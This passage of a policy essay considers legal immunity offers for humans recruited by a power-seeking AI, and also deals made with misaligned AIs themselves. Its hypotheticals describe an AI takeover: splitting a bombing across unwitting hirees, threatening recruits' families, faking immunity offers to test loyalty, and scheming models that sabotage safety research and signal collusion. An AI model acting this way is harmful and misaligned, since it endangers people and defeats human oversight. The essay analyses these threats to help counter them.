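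The AI's opponents also need different kinds of defection before and after it gains power. Beforehand, they need information, and one engineer who names a server may matter more than a hundred couriers who quit. Afterwards, if the AI still depends on millions of workers, as Timothy Lee expects, they need large numbers of people to stop work together. An offer made then would have to cover ordinary employees as well as criminals, and it could not require each of them to confess.

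### What the law would make of them

An ally's criminal liability depends partly on what he knew. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines English law on "taskers", people hired by AI agents. Someone who carries out part of a crime without knowing it is an innocent agent, and the law holds whoever set him to work responsible. Krook's oldest example is a man who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder.

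An AI could use this rule by dividing its plans among several people. Krook imagines an agent that hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, a third to rent storage and a fourth to buy tickets to a big match. Each errand is legal, and none of the four could guess that they were preparing a bombing. In all five scenarios he considers, the tasker's guilt depends on what the tasker knew.

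To convict someone of helping with a crime, a prosecutor must show that the helper knew the essential facts that made the act a crime. Deliberately not asking may count as knowing. A man who takes $2,000 to leave a sealed bag under a car and deliberately doesn't look inside is therefore at more risk of conviction than one who delivers a pizza box for $10.

People are reckless when they knowingly take an unreasonable risk of harm without intending it. Recklessness is enough for some crimes, including arson in England. A recruit who throws a petrol bomb at a van beside a house may be guilty of endangering the people inside even if he hoped they were out. International courts usually require more. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, writes that their statutes generally require a high degree of guilty intent or knowledge for most crimes, and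 that most scholars want responsibility to stay with the humans behind a machine. An unwitting ally would have little to fear from such a court, but someone who knowingly helped with an atrocity could not shift the blame onto the AI.

Encouragement by an AI does not excuse a crime either. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, broke into royal grounds with a crossbow to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika chatbot about the plan, and it had replied, "That's very wise." Krook notes that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Chail still received a nine-year sentence.

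Duress is a narrow defence in English law. It covers someone who commits a crime because of a threat to kill or seriously injure him or a person close to him, but only if a reasonably firm person would have been likely to give in too and there was no safe way out, such as going to the police. It is never a defence to murder. A threat to reveal a secret or an earlier crime is not enough, so victims of the most common kind of blackmail have no defence, though a judge may take the blackmail into account in sentencing. In 2005 the House of Lords also refused the defence to people who choose to associate with criminals when they should have foreseen threats of violence. That would probably exclude a courier who had accepted several arson jobs before his handler threatened his family.

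An ally who carried out a task for the AI (a "tasker") may also be the only person anyone can punish. The AI is not a legal person, its developer may not have foreseen the crime, and its user may have asked for nothing illegal or may have hidden his identity. Krook points out that the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the tasker responsible. But he adds that the tasker may have messages showing whether the AI was following its user's instructions or had gone beyond them. If investigators cannot find this out another way, they could lose their best witness by punishing the tasker.

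### Strict liability for people hired by AI agents

Krook wants users and taskers to face strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, when the risks of working with AI agents are common knowledge. People would then think harder before doing odd jobs for an AI. His detailed discussion of taskers is milder. Their liability there still depends on what they knew, and he expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care. For example, a tasker asked by an AI to accept a huge transfer of money would have to make enquiries first.

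Strict liability would make confession more dangerous for people who have been deceived. Suppose a woman discovers that a device she installed for an AI has helped it break into a hospital's computers. If the law punishes only people who knew what they were helping with, she thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of punishment if she reports it, because she might not be believed, and a 20 per cent chance if she keeps quiet, because the police might trace her. With a penalty of 10, her expected penalty is 1 for reporting and 2 for silence, so she does better to report. Under strict liability, her ignorance is no defence, so the chance of punishment might be 90 per cent if she reports and 30 per cent if she keeps quiet. Her expected penalty is then 9 for reporting and 3 for silence. Cutting the penalty from 10 to 1 would reduce these to 0.9 and 0.3, so she would still do better to keep quiet.

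The rule would also let the AI threaten to report her for a real offence, even though she is innocent. And the rule might not deter many people, because a recruit who believes his handler is a man called Roman will not think a law on AI agents applies to him.

The law could keep most of the deterrent while exempting anyone who reports the job soon after discovering what it was for. The state could take back the fee so that nobody could profit by doing the work and then reporting it. Krook's duty of care could work the same way if courts treated a prompt report as part of reasonable care.

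### A workable offer

A legislature would have to offer immunity in advance, because officials who improvise an offer during a crisis would have no record of keeping it. An AI company could offer money or a new job, but it cannot promise that anyone will escape prosecution. A single government cannot promise enough either. An accountant in Lagos who paid for a server in Ireland, which the AI used to rob people in Brazil, might need protection from prosecutors in all three countries. States could agree to respect each other's grants of immunity, at least for crimes short of killing. They should tell people that an international court might still prosecute those involved in atrocities.

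The law could give full immunity for fraud, computer crime, damage to property and hiding the AI's equipment. For killings and serious injuries, a published maximum sentence seems better than immunity or exclusion. Victims and voters are unlikely to accept immunity for murder, but murderers who are excluded would have a strong reason to keep fighting, and they may know the most. People who did not know what they were doing should receive a written statement that they have committed no offence, so that they don't have to accept a pardon for a crime they didn't commit.

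An intelligent AI could exploit a cut-off date meant to discourage new crimes. If the offer of leniency covers nothing done after 1 March, the AI needs only to get each recruit to commit one more crime on 2 March to leave them open to punishment again. It would be safer to reduce the leniency gradually for later crimes, and to treat later crimes committed under threat like earlier ones.

In return, the ally would list the accounts, devices, passwords and people he knew about, and hand over his messages. Immunity would cover only the crimes he disclosed, which would give him a reason to disclose them all. Investigators can check much of this quickly, for example by trying the passwords, and that reduces the danger of false testimony. They should reward honesty even when the information is useless. A courier may know only an address, and the AI may have lied to him about that. If he had to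 produce something valuable, he might invent it.

A race to confess first, like the one between price-fixing firms, would work poorly among people who have never met. Someone who thinks he is probably the two-hundredth to come forward may conclude that he is too late. Giving everyone who comes forward basic protection, and an extra reward for new information, would avoid this. Each person could also have his own deadline, such as 30 days after he learns that his handler is an AI or that the offer exists. It would often be hard to prove when he learned this, so officials would have to give people the benefit of the doubt.

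Protection has to start before the AI notices that a recruit has left. Officers would need to separate him from his phone and anything else the AI could listen through, and move any relatives it might send someone to hurt. If the AI knows an embarrassing secret about him, a counsellor could help him tell his family first, so that the AI has less to reveal. He may also need company, as people coming out of chatbot-led delusions did, because he may have talked to the AI more than to anyone else.

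### How a defector could tell the offer from a trap

A recruit who receives an offer of immunity has to consider that the AI may have sent it to test him. Russian handlers have already posed as Ukrainian security officers, and an AI could imitate an officer's voice and face in a video call. Punishing a few recruits for answering false offers would make the rest afraid to answer a real one.

Better proof of identity would only partly solve this. A government could sign its messages with a code that nobody else can produce, but someone who checks the code on a phone that the AI controls will see whatever the AI chooses to show. Videos of former allies living safely would be just as hard to trust, though similar radio messages encouraged fighters in Uganda to defect.

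A more robust design would never ask anyone to reply. Governments could publish the terms on paper, teach them in schools and post them in police stations, well before anyone needed them. A defector would choose which police station, court or lawyer's office to visit and when, and would start the process in person. Uganda's amnesty let rebels report to religious leaders as well as soldiers, and a similar choice would help people who distrust the police. If everyone knows that the genuine offer works only this way, recruits can tell that a message asking them to click on a link or meet an officer in a car park is fake.

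Some danger would remain, because the AI might have an ally in the police or be able to read their computers. If it had compromised one station in twenty, a recruit who picked one at random would have a 5 per cent chance of reaching a compromised station, but one who went where a message directed him might have a far higher chance. Officers could lower the risk further by taking the first statement on paper with an independent lawyer in the room. None of this would help much if the AI already controlled the state. Recruits would then have to rely on someone they knew personally, and few could be sure that person was safe.

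### Deals with the AI itself

Researchers have thought much more about offering deals to misaligned AIs than to the people who help them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, warn that conflicting goals could lead humans and human-level AIs into catastrophic violence. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Salib thinks an AI with no rights can get what it wants only by seizing power, and that he would let AIs own property and make contracts. *Model Amnesty Project* proposes an amnesty for AIs capable of escaping, arguing that a model living under an amnesty is less dangerous than a rogue one.

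The most detailed plan, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, concerns AIs that are misaligned but too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or explain the signals it uses to collude with other models. In return, the AI company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The trustees would hold back most of the money until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

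As with an offer to human allies, the main difficulty with these plans is making the promise believable. Developers often test AIs in invented situations, so an AI has good reason to suspect that a deal is another test. Transformer describes a proposal for developers to attach an "honest" label to genuine offers and never misuse it. Like the rule that a real amnesty never asks for a reply, the label depends on people following a simple practice long before it matters. A reader's comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that no AI company can guarantee it will have the power to keep a long-term promise. The same is true of governments facing a possible takeover.

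In other ways the human ally is much easier to bargain with than an AI. He can sue if the state breaks its word, he remembers what it promised, and he fairly obviously wants to stay out of prison. An AI may forget the negotiation when it ends, and nobody is sure what it wants. When researchers gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to a task, with up to $4,000 for causes it chose, it took the deal more than three-quarters of the time. But offering the money changed its behaviour no more than offering it a chance to take its objection to a member of Anthropic's staff.

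Offers to the AI and to its human allies could also affect each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests giving immunity to the first AI agent that reports a secret agreement, with smaller benefits for those that report later. A similar race could arise between an AI and its human allies. An AI that settled with its developers might hand over its record of what its allies had done, and an ally who thought this likely would do better to confess first. The AI would have a similar reason to distrust an ally who knew where its copies were. A government could encourage this suspicion by announcing both offers on the same day, though an ally who believed in the AI might dismiss the news as a trick by its enemies.
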